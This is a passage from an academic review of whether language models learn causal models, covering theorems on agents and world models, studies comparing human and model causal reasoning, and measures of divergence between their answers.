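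Proving the conjecture would also require identifying the process that put causal facts into the training data, and showing that repeating those facts was the best way to reduce training error. Zečević and colleagues consider both steps infeasible in practice. This makes the conjecture hard to refute too, because a sceptic can always suppose that the training data contained the correct answer.

### Text as a record of experiments

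Besides stating conclusions, documents such as trial reports, repair manuals and recipes record what somebody did and what happened next. In the two-variable example, a single sentence could be decisive: "We set X to 1 forty times, and Y was 1 in 21 of them." If X caused Y, Y would have been 1 all forty times. Like a student who reads about the experiment in a textbook, a language model that has read this sentence has evidence from an intervention it did not perform.

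In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, however, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) describe an evaluation in which GPT models often identified causal relations between events that had none. They suggest that this is because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore", but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. If so, a language model can learn from text which arrows to draw in a causal graph much better than which to leave out, and the missing arrows are the informative part of the graph.

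Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply instead, in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, that a learner that can't discover how a particular system works by watching may still learn how to find out. They trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents were later allowed to act, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Language models could also apply such strategies after reading a few examples, provided the examples included explanations.

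This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can't prepare a system to investigate causes. It doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings included interventions and the agents could intervene themselves when tested. It also doesn't show that a language model has an accurate causal model of anything before it starts to experiment.

### The argument from test scores

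In 2023 the main evidence against the sceptics was how well language models performed on causal tasks. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked the cause correctly in 97% of pairs of variables, 13 percentage points above the best earlier method. The models also scored 92% on a counterfactual test, a gain of 20 points, and 86% at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short stories. These results were striking at the time but are now mainly of historical interest.

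High accuracy on the Tübingen pairs doesn't settle the dispute either. The collection contains measurements of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Researchers built it to test whether algorithms could identify the cause from the measurements, but the language models received only the variables' names. Many people already know that altitude affects temperature, so they can answer that pair without data. Zečević and colleagues point out that other pairs are obscure, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk, and that the collection's creators don't guarantee that every listed answer is right. High accuracy therefore shows that a language model knows many causal facts, which the sceptics never denied.

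The counterfactual test is closer to the disputed ability, but it is easy. According to Zhao and colleagues, each item typically gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it. More recent language models do very well on the test, but this doesn't show that they could handle several interacting events or causes that the text leaves out.

Asking a language model about things that don't exist prevents it from answering by repeating text it was trained on. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal models as computer programs, with meaningless four-letter words as variables. Running a program gives the correct answer to any interventional or counterfactual question about it. They then fine-tuned a language model by rewarding correct answers. The model improved on other researchers' tests, on systems described in ordinary language, and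 on medical material it had not been trained on.

Facts about a nonsense system don't help answer questions about a medical one, so the language model must have learned something about how to reason from a causal model. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat causal facts. But each question included a full description of the system, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn to *use* a causal model it is given and leaves open whether it can build one from scattered documents.

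### Recovering a causal model from choices

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This holds for any agent, however it was trained, including one trained only on text.

Choices between a bet and a sure payment can reveal the probabilities in a person's causal model. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that somebody turns on Ana's sprinkler by hand. Ana can choose between a bet that pays $1 if the lawn is wet in the morning and a sure payment. Her causal model gives the wet lawn a probability of 0.892, so she should prefer the bet until the sure payment reaches 89.2 cents. An observer who sees the amount at which she switches to the sure payment learns her value for P(E=1 | do(C2=1)),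 where C2 is the sprinkler. Rain is as strong a cause as the sprinkler, so a bet on a night when cloud seeding guaranteed rain would reveal the same value for P(E=1 | do(C1=1)).

If somebody turns the sprinkler *off*, Ana should change her mind at 46 cents. The difference between the two prices shows that her causal model has an arrow from sprinkler to lawn. Suppose Ben has watched the same nights without recording the rain, and believes that something unseen both starts the sprinkler and wets the lawn. He would change his mind at 67.6 cents in both cases, because he thinks that turning the sprinkler on or off doesn't affect the lawn.

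The proof mixes interventions, rather than using sure payments, to find the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent wins $1 for correctly predicting "wet" or "dry". With probability q somebody turns the sprinkler on, and otherwise somebody makes sure that the lawn is dry. If the lawn has a 0.892 chance of being wet when somebody turns the sprinkler on, its overall chance of being wet is 0.892q. The agent should predict "wet" only if this is above one half, so its prediction changes at q = 0.5605. A researcher who sees only where the prediction changes can divide 0.5 by 0.5605 to recover 0.892.

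To find the arrows into a variable, the researcher repeats the procedure while using interventions to hold all the other variables fixed. If changing the value of one of these other variables alters the recovered probability, there is an arrow from it to the variable being studied. Starting with the variables that directly affect the payoff, the researcher can work backwards to their causes, including causes that the agent never observes. The theorem shows that a surprising amount can be recovered from a single decision, which goes beyond the idea that good decisions need good information.

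The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a bet on the weather doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended beyond such cases.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment. Otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
- The changes include every *local intervention*, which fixes, shifts or reverses a variable without looking at the others, and every random mixture of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no chance to practise.
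- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions. In one such case, a variable affects how much an outcome varies but not its average, so it never changes the best decision.

A perfect agent reveals the exact causal model. For an imperfect agent, the theorem limits the error in terms of *regret*, the expected payoff the agent loses by not making the best decision. If regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most roughly proportional to δ. For example, an agent in the wet-or-dry game whose regret can reach 5 cents might switch anywhere between q = 0.533 and q = 0.589. The researcher would then put the chance of a wet lawn somewhere between 0.85 and 0.94, and could miss an arrow that changed that chance by only one or two percentage points.

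Richens and Everitt's result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. If the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the right causal model, then no agent trained on that data with those assumptions can be sure of choosing well after every intervention. Their theorem therefore shows that language models would have causal models if they were robust enough, but not that they have them now.

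### Agents that can pursue many goals

The first theorem concerns agents that cope with changed environments. In a sequel, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent must achieve each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that the agent's choices then reveal P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

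√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an action works half the time, and an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error in the estimate of the action's success rate is at most 0.10. If it can handle goals of only 11 steps, the error is at most 0.32. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can manage long tasks.

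The method again relies on finding the point at which an agent switches its choice. Suppose an agent must press an unreliable button 100 times, and must first choose between two targets, "at most k successes" and "more than k successes". If it knows that the button works 80% of the time, it should choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 95. The value of k at which it switches, close to 80, shows how reliable it thinks the button is. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know this, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from its choices.

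They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's conditions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer applied. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the approach may work for imperfect agents, although the simulation was much simpler than the world described in text.

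Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole environment. He also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, the theorem needs far fewer goals, though the number still grows exponentially with the goals' length. His proof makes the result seem weaker as an account of understanding. Because there is no time limit, an agent can achieve these goals by moving at random after its first action, and it may not know when it has achieved one. It only has to work out which of the two targets is more likely to be met.

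The model recovered in the sequel is also weaker than a full causal model. It includes the effects of the agent's actions, but it may not show which of two variables affects the other when both change at the same moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A language model that is good at many long tasks might therefore still lack the causal knowledge needed to predict what happens when somebody changes how the system works.

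### What no finite test can supply

Applying either theorem to a language model requires evidence that the model meets the theorem's conditions. A test can provide only part of that evidence for the theorem about changed environments.

| What the theorem assumes | What a test can supply |
|---|---|
| Good decisions under every mixture of local interventions | Decisions in a limited number of cases |
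| Regret below a limit in every case | An average score, and the worst result among the cases tried |
| A known payoff that the agent pursues | A payoff stated in the prompt, which the language model may not pursue |
| Exact knowledge of what has changed | A description in words, which may hint at the answer |

The number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of variables. A local intervention can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, fix it at 0, fix it at 1 or reverse it, so ten such variables allow 4^10 combinations, more than a million, not counting mixtures. A language model that chose correctly in 10,000 of these combinations could in principle have a separate rule for each. Similarly, a language model could average 95% accuracy and still get every question about one causal arrow wrong.

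No finite test could prove a claim about all possible cases, and psychologists don't demand such proof for people either. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students, for example, answered a few questions each. Researchers can instead compare explanations of the answers they get. If a handful of probabilities predicts a language model's choices in thousands of new cases, it is much more plausible that the language model has something like a causal model than that it has thousands of unrelated rules.

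Even perfect choices would not settle whether an agent understands causality. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorems show someone could extract a causal model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one when it decides. Zečević and colleagues distinguish understanding causality from merely knowing it, but concede that if the two blur together, nobody could tell them apart from a system's output. A person who has only read that mountains are cold also merely "knows" it in this sense. If no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding, the distinction is no use for comparing people with language models.

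Evidence from inside a system can help here. Richens and Everitt cite a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a small GPT model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even if that board was unlike any in its training data. This shows that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of what generated them, and that the system uses it. But Othello has simple, fixed rules, and every move in the training data was an action whose consequences were reflected in later moves.

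### Evidence that would settle it

The remaining disagreement is whether a language model can combine information from its training documents into a causal model, and use it to answer questions whose answers aren't in those documents. This is testable, but current models were trained on so much text that no one can be sure what it left out. A cleaner experiment would train language models from scratch on documents about an invented world, so that the researchers knew every fact in the documents.

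Two versions of the documents could describe the same correlations but report different results from a few experiments. In one version, setting X changes Y, while in the other it doesn't, because a hidden variable U controls both. The researchers would ask about combinations of interventions that appear in neither version, using many bets like those on Ana's lawn. They would fit a causal model to half of the choices and use it to predict the other half.

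A causal parrot should answer correctly when the documents report the experiment in question, and otherwise rely on the correlations, which are the same in both versions. A language model that had built a causal model should give different answers after reading the two versions, even about unreported interventions, and the fitted model should predict its remaining choices. Changing the wording should make little difference. A third version, without reports of experiments or statements about causes, would serve as a check. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the language model could not work out from this version which of the two worlds the documents described, so consistent success would mean that the researchers had left a clue in the text.

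## The view that people and language models both reason by pattern matching

Sceptics often point out that a language model can solve a problem, then fail on another version that differs only in an irrelevant detail, such as which food is on a table. They argue that an agent with a causal model would give the same answer both times, so the language model must be matching patterns from its training text. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reply that people fail in the same way. They hold that everyday causal reasoning, in both people and language models, responds to the whole content of a situation and not just to its causal structure. If they are right, such errors can't show that only machines lack understanding.

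### Why content matters

Psychologists call it a *content effect* when people reason better about some subjects than others although the logic is the same. The argument "All nurses drink coffee, and some coffee drinkers are tired, so some nurses are tired" is invalid, because the tired coffee drinkers might all have other jobs, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is so believable. Fewer people would accept the same argument with "astronauts" in place of "tired". *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and several language models on newly written arguments like these. Believable conclusions misled both, and the arguments that people found hard tended to be hard for the language models too.

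Those were logic puzzles, and somebody can be bad at logic but good at working out what causes what. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore turned to everyday events. They challenge the idea that people reason with *world models*, which are representations that preserve the structure of real things and processes. A causal model is the part of a world model that covers what affects what. In a world model, "north of" should work the same way whether the thing to the north is a city or a painting.

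Studdiford and Lupyan use "pattern matching" to mean that a network settles on a response to everything in the situation at once, including unstated background knowledge, rather than just linking "glass" with "breaks". In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) show how powerful this can be by replacing most of the meaningful words in various texts with nonsense and asking language models to translate the result. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Another worked out that a garbled news item, published that same day, was about an American football player's catches and his $12 million contract, although it got the teams wrong. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call pattern matching "a key ingredient" of real intelligence, not an alternative to it.

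### People's errors in everyday stories

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 very short stories about somebody called Ali, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. Some left out the outcome and others left out the cause. The stories fell into 11 categories, including these eight:

| What the question tests | Example | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A change of state | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet? | 0.93 |
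| A movement | Ali tilts a table with a ball on it. Does the ball roll? | 0.86 |
| No change of state | An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet? | 0.77 |
| No movement | A glass of wine is on the table. Ali bumps the lamp. Does the wine spill? | 0.68 |
| Front, behind, left or right of a distant place | Chicago is behind Ali. Ali turns around. Where is Chicago? | 0.75 |
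| The same for a nearby object | A painting is behind Ali. Ali turns around. Where is the painting? | 0.68 |
| Compass direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Where is Chicago? | 0.61 |
| The same for a nearby object | A painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Where is the painting? | 0.50 |

The main group consisted of 142 people, recruited online in January 2025. Each answered 55 questions, and only about 18 people answered each question. Their average accuracy was 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Of the 46 language models tested, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. The model that best matched people was gemma-4-12b, a small model from Google. It scored only 0.61, but its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across categories. The match would mean little if some participants had secretly been language models, so Studdiford and Lupyan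 looked for a separate cluster of participants whose answers closely followed a model's. They found none.

People did worst when they had to notice that an action would change nothing. When soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on, 85% said that the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table, only 31% chose "colder" over "warmer". Yet when people read that the soup got colder and had to choose where it had been, 95% correctly chose the table. Most people evidently know that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, but they often failed to use this knowledge when predicting the outcome. A defender of causal models could call this a failure of performance rather than competence.

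In a further experiment, another 175 people read six stories, each in 16 versions that differed by one word, the name of an object. In one story, a food or drink is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader says whether the food or drink gets colder or warmer. With coffee, 79% of people correctly answered "colder", compared with under 1% with stew. The causal structure is identical, so a reasoner who considered only whether the object was on the stove would treat the two alike. However, in a June 2026 version of the paper, stew is among the easier foods and broth among the hardest, so the ranking of particular foods is less secure than the finding that accuracy varies by food.

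Random guessing can't explain the stew result, since guessers would be right about half the time. A retest also counts against guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group (the paper gives its size as 70 in one place and 49 in another) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. The odds of a wrong answer on the retest were 3.84 times as high if the first answer had been wrong, though consistency varied between categories.

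### Switching off parts of a language model

Similar errors could still have different causes. Studdiford and Lupyan could look for those causes inside language models, which nobody can do with a person's reasoning. They examined *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A model has hundreds of them or more.

To find out what an attention head responds to, they compared two kinds of change to a story. Replacing "soup" with "porridge" changes the content but not the right answer, while replacing "table" with "stove" changes the right answer. They ran the language model on an altered story, recorded the head's output, and inserted it into the same head while the model was reading the original. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two answers. They called the head content-sensitive if, on average over many stories,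 the output from the "porridge" version moved the preference more, and abstraction-sensitive if the output from the "stove" version did.

Next they switched off increasing numbers of heads, up to half of those in the model. In gemma-4-12b, switching off content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation with people's answers by about 0.21 more than switching off random heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had about the same effect as switching off random ones. The pattern held across 15 models, with an average extra drop of 0.12 for content-sensitive heads. On the stories that differed by one word, the extra drop for gemma-4-12b was 0.61.

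This is good evidence that the parts of a language model that respond to content produce much of its resemblance to people, but weaker evidence about how people think. In the June version of the study, which used gemma-2-27b, the heads that most influenced the model's answers predicted people's accuracy on the main set of questions no better than random heads did.

Sensitivity to content doesn't rule out a causal model either. Anybody predicting what will happen to food left on a table needs to know what the food is, because ice cream warms up and soup cools down. An attention head that passes on the word "soup" might be supplying a causal model with this information.

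The resemblance could also come from the training text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate the simplified picture of the world that people express in writing, not the world itself. If many stories describe somebody turning on a stove to heat food, a language model will learn to predict warm food after a stove comes on. The model could then make the same errors as people, whatever mechanism causes those errors in people.

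### Errors or sensible readings?

Readers normally assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason. If Ali turns on the stove while the stew is on the table, they will naturally infer that he is about to heat the stew, so "warmer" is a sensible guess about what happens next. Coffee on a table is probably in a cup, ready to drink, so Ali is more likely to be using the stove for something else.

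The instructions encouraged this reading by asking for "the most likely word/phrase" to fill the blank, which could mean the most likely continuation of the story rather than the physical effect of the events described. This explanation fits well with the fact that almost everybody gave the same "wrong" answer about stew. They may have understood the question differently from the person who wrote it.

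Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one story, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close to him. The official answer is that the ball is still close to him, but fewer than 10% of people agreed. In another, Ali bumps a wine glass and the wine spills on the floor. The official answer, which 27% chose, is that the glass was on the floor, but wine from a glass on a table can easily reach the floor.

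Studdiford and Lupyan partly answer this objection. People had to choose between two outcomes, one of which the story made more likely, and their errors were consistent when they were retested. But people who interpreted the story the same way both times would also give consistent answers. The second group also had to justify their repeated answers in writing, and those justifications are the best place to look for unstated assumptions about what Ali was going to do.

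Other questions support the pattern-matching view more strongly, because no natural reading makes the popular wrong answer right. When told that Ali throws a baseball forward and a window is behind him, only 45% of people said that the window doesn't break. When told that he knocks over an empty glass, 38% said that the table gets wet. To justify the wrong answers, a reader would have to add something unlikely to the story, such as a rebound or a second glass. People seem to have responded to "baseball" and "window", or to "knocks over" and "glass", and overlooked that the window was behind Ali or that the glass was empty.

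Wrong answers to the compass questions are also hard to explain as sensible readings of the questions, since turning around never changes what is north of you. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings a map to mind, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think about north and south. The averages of 0.61 and 0.50 fit this suggestion. But people did better when a man was north of Ali than when a lake was, although a lake is much more likely to be on a map. Studdiford and Lupyan also write that people judge front, behind, left and right better for nearby things, but their own averages are 0.68 for nearby objects and 0.75 for distant places. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which changes of content will matter, so for now the view can explain differences only after they have been found.

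### Why the most accurate models match people less

The model that best matched people did worse than they did, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 did much better than people and resembled them less. This is surprising if neural networks solve problems by pattern matching, because better networks might then be expected to make fewer errors but still do worst on the same questions. One explanation is that more capable models have acquired abstract causal models that weaker ones lack. The shared errors would then be specific to weaker models.

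Studdiford and Lupyan reject this explanation. They suggest that the stronger models have learned, possibly in later stages of training, to form abstractions that suit the task at hand, rather than having more abstract representations overall. Research on people makes this plausible. In a well-known puzzle, people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which mathematicians did better than other people at this but still got it right less than half the time, so training had improved their abstract reasoning without making it reliable.

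DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought provide further support for the view. They tended to be longer on questions that people got wrong more often, even after allowing for the category of question and for how strongly another model favoured the right answer. A highly accurate model may therefore have difficulty with some of the same questions as people and overcome it by writing more. This makes the gap in accuracy weaker evidence against the view, but it doesn't show that the model overcomes the difficulty by matching patterns, because somebody with a causal model would also work through a problem step by step.

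The match between individual questions is also looser than the high correlation across categories suggests. On average across 42 openly available models, people's accuracy on questions about unchanged states was about four percentage points higher when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. On compass questions there was almost no difference. For the best-matching model, gemma-4-12b, the difference on both kinds of question was eight to ten points when people had to pick the cause, and about five or six when they had to pick the outcome. So most models, like people, do poorly on compass questions in general, but not on the same ones.

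### The case for human world models

Studdiford and Lupyan list Yildirim and Paul among those who think that people reason with world models while language models only match patterns, but their claim is milder. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul say that people have "worldly" knowledge, which people grasp by using a world model. They say that language models have "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to perform a wide range of tasks, and may have recovered parts of a world model along the way. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object even to this milder claim, arguing that it treats language models as agents when they are only models.

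Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that it was comparing how often phrases occur together, which works less well for rarer phrases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows the kind of failure they take as a sign that a world model is missing. They judged the answers by their own intuition and had no human baseline for the question about spheres and cubes.

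Studdiford and Lupyan's results show why a human baseline is necessary. If getting coffee right and stew wrong is compatible with having a world model, so is getting balls right and spheres wrong. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff similarly argue that critics who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of text should specify which abilities the models lack and show that they lack them. On this point the case for equal standards is convincing, whichever view of human reasoning is right.

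But Yildirim and Paul can also explain people's errors. Detailed world models take effort to use, so people simplify them to fit the task. Yildirim and Paul cite research by Ho and colleagues on people planning a route through a maze, who seem to represent only the walls that matter for their route. Likewise, somebody who reads quickly might use a causal model that includes the stove and the food but leaves out the table.

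Studdiford and Lupyan's view also has trouble explaining the experiments on seeing and doing. Waldmann and Hagmayer's students saw the same data but gave different answers because they had read about different causal graphs. The blood substances in the questions, "sonin" and "xanthan", were invented, so the students could not have relied on familiar content. A supporter of pattern matching could reply that "one cause with two effects" is a familiar pattern, and Studdiford and Lupyan allow for patterns at various levels of abstraction. But if a pattern can be as abstract as a causal graph, there is little difference left between the two views. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

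### A result that would divide the two views

The coffee and stew answers don't show whether a reader is pattern matching, because the same causal graph can produce both answers if one probability differs. For example, a reader might assume that food gets warmer only if it is on a stove that is on, and also consider whether Ali will move the food there. If the reader puts the chance of that move at 10% for coffee and 90% for stew, the reader should answer "colder" for coffee and "warmer" for stew.

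An experiment could measure that probability directly. Researchers would ask people how hot each food is at the start and how likely Ali is to move it, then use the answers to predict each person's choice between "colder" and "warmer". They could also give Ali another reason to use the stove, such as boiling an egg, and pay people for correctly predicting a thermometer reading in the food on the table. If the differences between foods then disappeared, people had been using a causal model with sensible unstated assumptions. If large differences remained, they would strongly support the pattern-matching view. Each person would have to answer both forms of the same questions. In the original study, each person saw only 55 of the 433 questions, so the 31% and 95% for soup come largely from different people and don't show that any one person was inconsistent.

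Teaching would be an even better test. Researchers could teach people, using only examples with paintings, that what is north of a person stays the same when the person turns around, and then ask about statues, dogs, lakes and cities. People who correct an abstract model of "north of" should improve on all of these at once. If people match patterns, they should improve most on objects that resemble paintings and least on lakes and cities. Language models could take the same test after fine-tuning on the painting stories alone.

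## How divergence is calculated, and what it should be measured against

*Divergence* is a number that measures how far a language model's answers, or the causal model fitted to them, are from people's. There are several ways to calculate it, and they can give opposite impressions of the same answers. For example, the language model that best matched people in Studdiford and Lupyan's study did well and badly on the same kinds of question as they did, but made more mistakes overall. Whether it is close to people depends on whether one compares the pattern of mistakes or their number.

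### Collecting answers that can be compared

People and language models first need to answer the same questions. Dettki and colleagues use 11 questions that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann wrote for students. In one story, urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Three of the questions are about how likely the effect is given the causes, two are about how likely one cause is given only the other, and six are about how likely a cause is when the effect is known to be present or absent.

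*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people should work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The *human baseline* for the collider questions, meaning the answers collected from people on the same task, comes from 48 students at one university. The students had a diagram of the causal graph on screen and answered with a slider that started at 50, while the language models received only text and output a number.

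Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, suggest that the slider pulled the students' answers towards the middle of the scale. The students' average answers spanned 66 points, compared with at least 78 for each of the four language models in that study. The later study also gave language models versions with nonsense names or irrelevant sentences. No students have answered those versions, so researchers can compare a language model's answers to them only with those of people who read different text.

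A single answer also contains some chance variation. Asking the same question again doesn't reveal how much, because people may recognise it and repeat their answer. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, disguised the repeats. They moved each question between five subject areas, swapped two effects that played the same role, and varied whether they asked for the probability that something was present or absent. This gave them 20 answers to each type of question from each of 29 people. Two answers from the same person to the same type of question differed by 11 to 14 points on average.

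A language model that always gives the same answer to one wording of a question may answer another wording differently, so rewording the question is a closer equivalent of Kolvoort's repeats than asking it again in the same words.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Suppose agent A uses the earlier causal model of the lawn, with a leak of 0.1 and causal strengths of 0.8. Agent B assumes a leak of 0.3 and strengths of 0.5. Both think each cause is present half the time and calculate perfectly.

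| Probability of | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect, with both causes | 0.964 | 0.825 | 0.139 |
| The effect, with one cause | 0.820 | 0.650 | 0.170 |
| The effect, with neither cause | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| C1, given the effect and C2 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.019 |
| C1, given the effect without C2 | 0.891 | 0.684 | 0.207 |

The collider studies measure agreement with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which compares only the order of the answers. If no two answers are tied, it is

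ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between an answer's rank for one agent and its rank for the other. A and B put their five answers in the same order, so every d is 0 and the correlation is a perfect 1. This is useful if people and language models use the scale differently, but it hides the fact that B thinks the effect three times as likely as A does when neither cause is present.

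The *mean absolute error* keeps the sizes of the differences:

MAE = (1/n) Σ|a − b|.

Here this measure is 0.147, or nearly 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It is the easiest measure to interpret, but it gives the same weight to a change from 50% to 60% as to a change from 0% to 10%, although only the second makes an impossible event possible.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* takes account of this. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p according to one agent and q according to the other, it is

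D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence measures how much worse q predicts the event than p does, on average, if p is right. With A's answers as p, the divergence is larger when both causes are present (0.093) than when one is (0.071), even though the absolute difference is smaller. The divergence also depends on whose answer is used as p. For the question with neither cause, it is 0.116 if A is right and 0.154 if B is. When people are the standard, their answer should be p.

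This measure has a serious problem when a language model answers 0 or 100. If people's answer is 20% and the model's is 0%, the divergence is infinite. Researchers can replace the 0 with a small number, but the result then depends largely on the number they choose. Replacing it with 1% gives a divergence of 0.43, while 0.1% gives 0.88. Mean absolute error is usually safer for typed answers on a 100-point scale.

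### Comparing patterns across answers

Some patterns in the answers reveal more about reasoning than the average gap does. For explaining away, the measure is

EA = P(C1 | E=1, C2=0) − P(C1 | E=1, C2=1).

A scores 0.351 and B scores 0.125, although both calculate perfectly. A higher leak and weaker causes are enough to weaken explaining away, as in the earlier lawn example. Dettki finds this combination in practice. Agents with weak explaining away or Markov violations had fitted leaks of 0.15 to 0.62, while agents with strong explaining away and no violations had leaks of at most 0.1.

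The definition of explaining away needs checking before figures from different papers are compared. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025) also describes it as the drop from P(C1 | E=1), the probability of C1 before anything is known about C2. By that definition, A scores only 0.12.

For Markov violations, the measure is

MV = |P(C1 | C2=1) − P(C1 | C2=0)|.

Both agents score 0, as would any agent regardless of its leak and causal strengths, because these parameters matter only once something is known about the effect. So if an agent accepts that the causes are independent, different assumptions about leak and strength can justify weak explaining away but not a Markov violation.

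The students may not have accepted this. The prompt for language models, which mirrors the students' instructions, says that each cause "can bring about the effect independently". A student could believe that and still think urban societies tend to be less religious. Rehder and Waldmann reversed the direction of variables for some students, which should cancel much of the effect of this outside knowledge on the average, though not on each person's answers.

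Uncertainty can also produce a violation without any mistake. *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning* (Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau, 2023) considers the chain X → Y → Z. If Y is present, somebody who is sure of the chain should ignore X when judging Z. But somebody who suspects that the variables are unrelated should treat the presence of both X and Y as a sign that the links are real, and so raise their estimate for Z. In a collider, doubt about how common the two causes are would make them dependent, though doubt about the links alone would not. Suppose a reasoner thinks it equally likely that both causes occur 70% of the time and that both occur 30% of the time. Seeing one cause makes the 70% rate more likely. The reasoner should then give the other cause a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.42 if the first was absent, so the MV is 0.16.

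Another explanation for Markov violations is that people imagine only a few possible cases, starting with typical ones such as everything present or everything absent. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* tested a prediction of this account with causal graphs in which no combination of values fitted all the links. The violations disappeared, but returned when one of the four links was changed from preventing its effect to producing it. This is good evidence that this sampling shortcut causes at least some violations.

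No agreed threshold separates a real violation from noise. Dettki uses 0.05, but chance variation alone could push one person's MV well above that. MV is the absolute difference between two answers that should be the same if the person respects independence. In the study by Kolvoort and colleagues, two answers that should have been the same differed by 0.11 to 0.14. A person whose answers varied that much would show an MV of this size without any bias. Researchers should therefore average the signed differences over people or repeats before taking the absolute value. The sign is also worth reporting, because MV does not distinguish between errors in opposite directions. The students rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, while GPT-4o rated it as slightly less likely.

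### Comparing fitted causal models

Divergence can also compare the causal models that best explain each agent's answers. To fit the leaky noisy-OR model, a computer searches for the leak b, the causal strengths m1 and m2, and the base rate of the causes that minimise

Σ(predicted answer − actual answer)².

The fitting procedure starts from several random points because a search can get stuck at values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall. For A and B, whose answers follow the formula exactly, the fit would recover the leaks and strengths we gave them. People's answers never follow the formula exactly, and an extra parameter can make the fit look better just by fitting noise.

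*Leave-one-out prediction* guards against this. The researchers fit the causal model to ten of the 11 questions, predict the remaining one, and repeat this until they have predicted every question. They then calculate

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the agent's average answer would have predicted better. The second sum measures how widely the answers are spread, so agents that use more of the scale have an advantage. With prediction errors of the same size, an agent whose answers span 66 points would have about 2.3 times the share of unexplained variation of one whose answers span 100.

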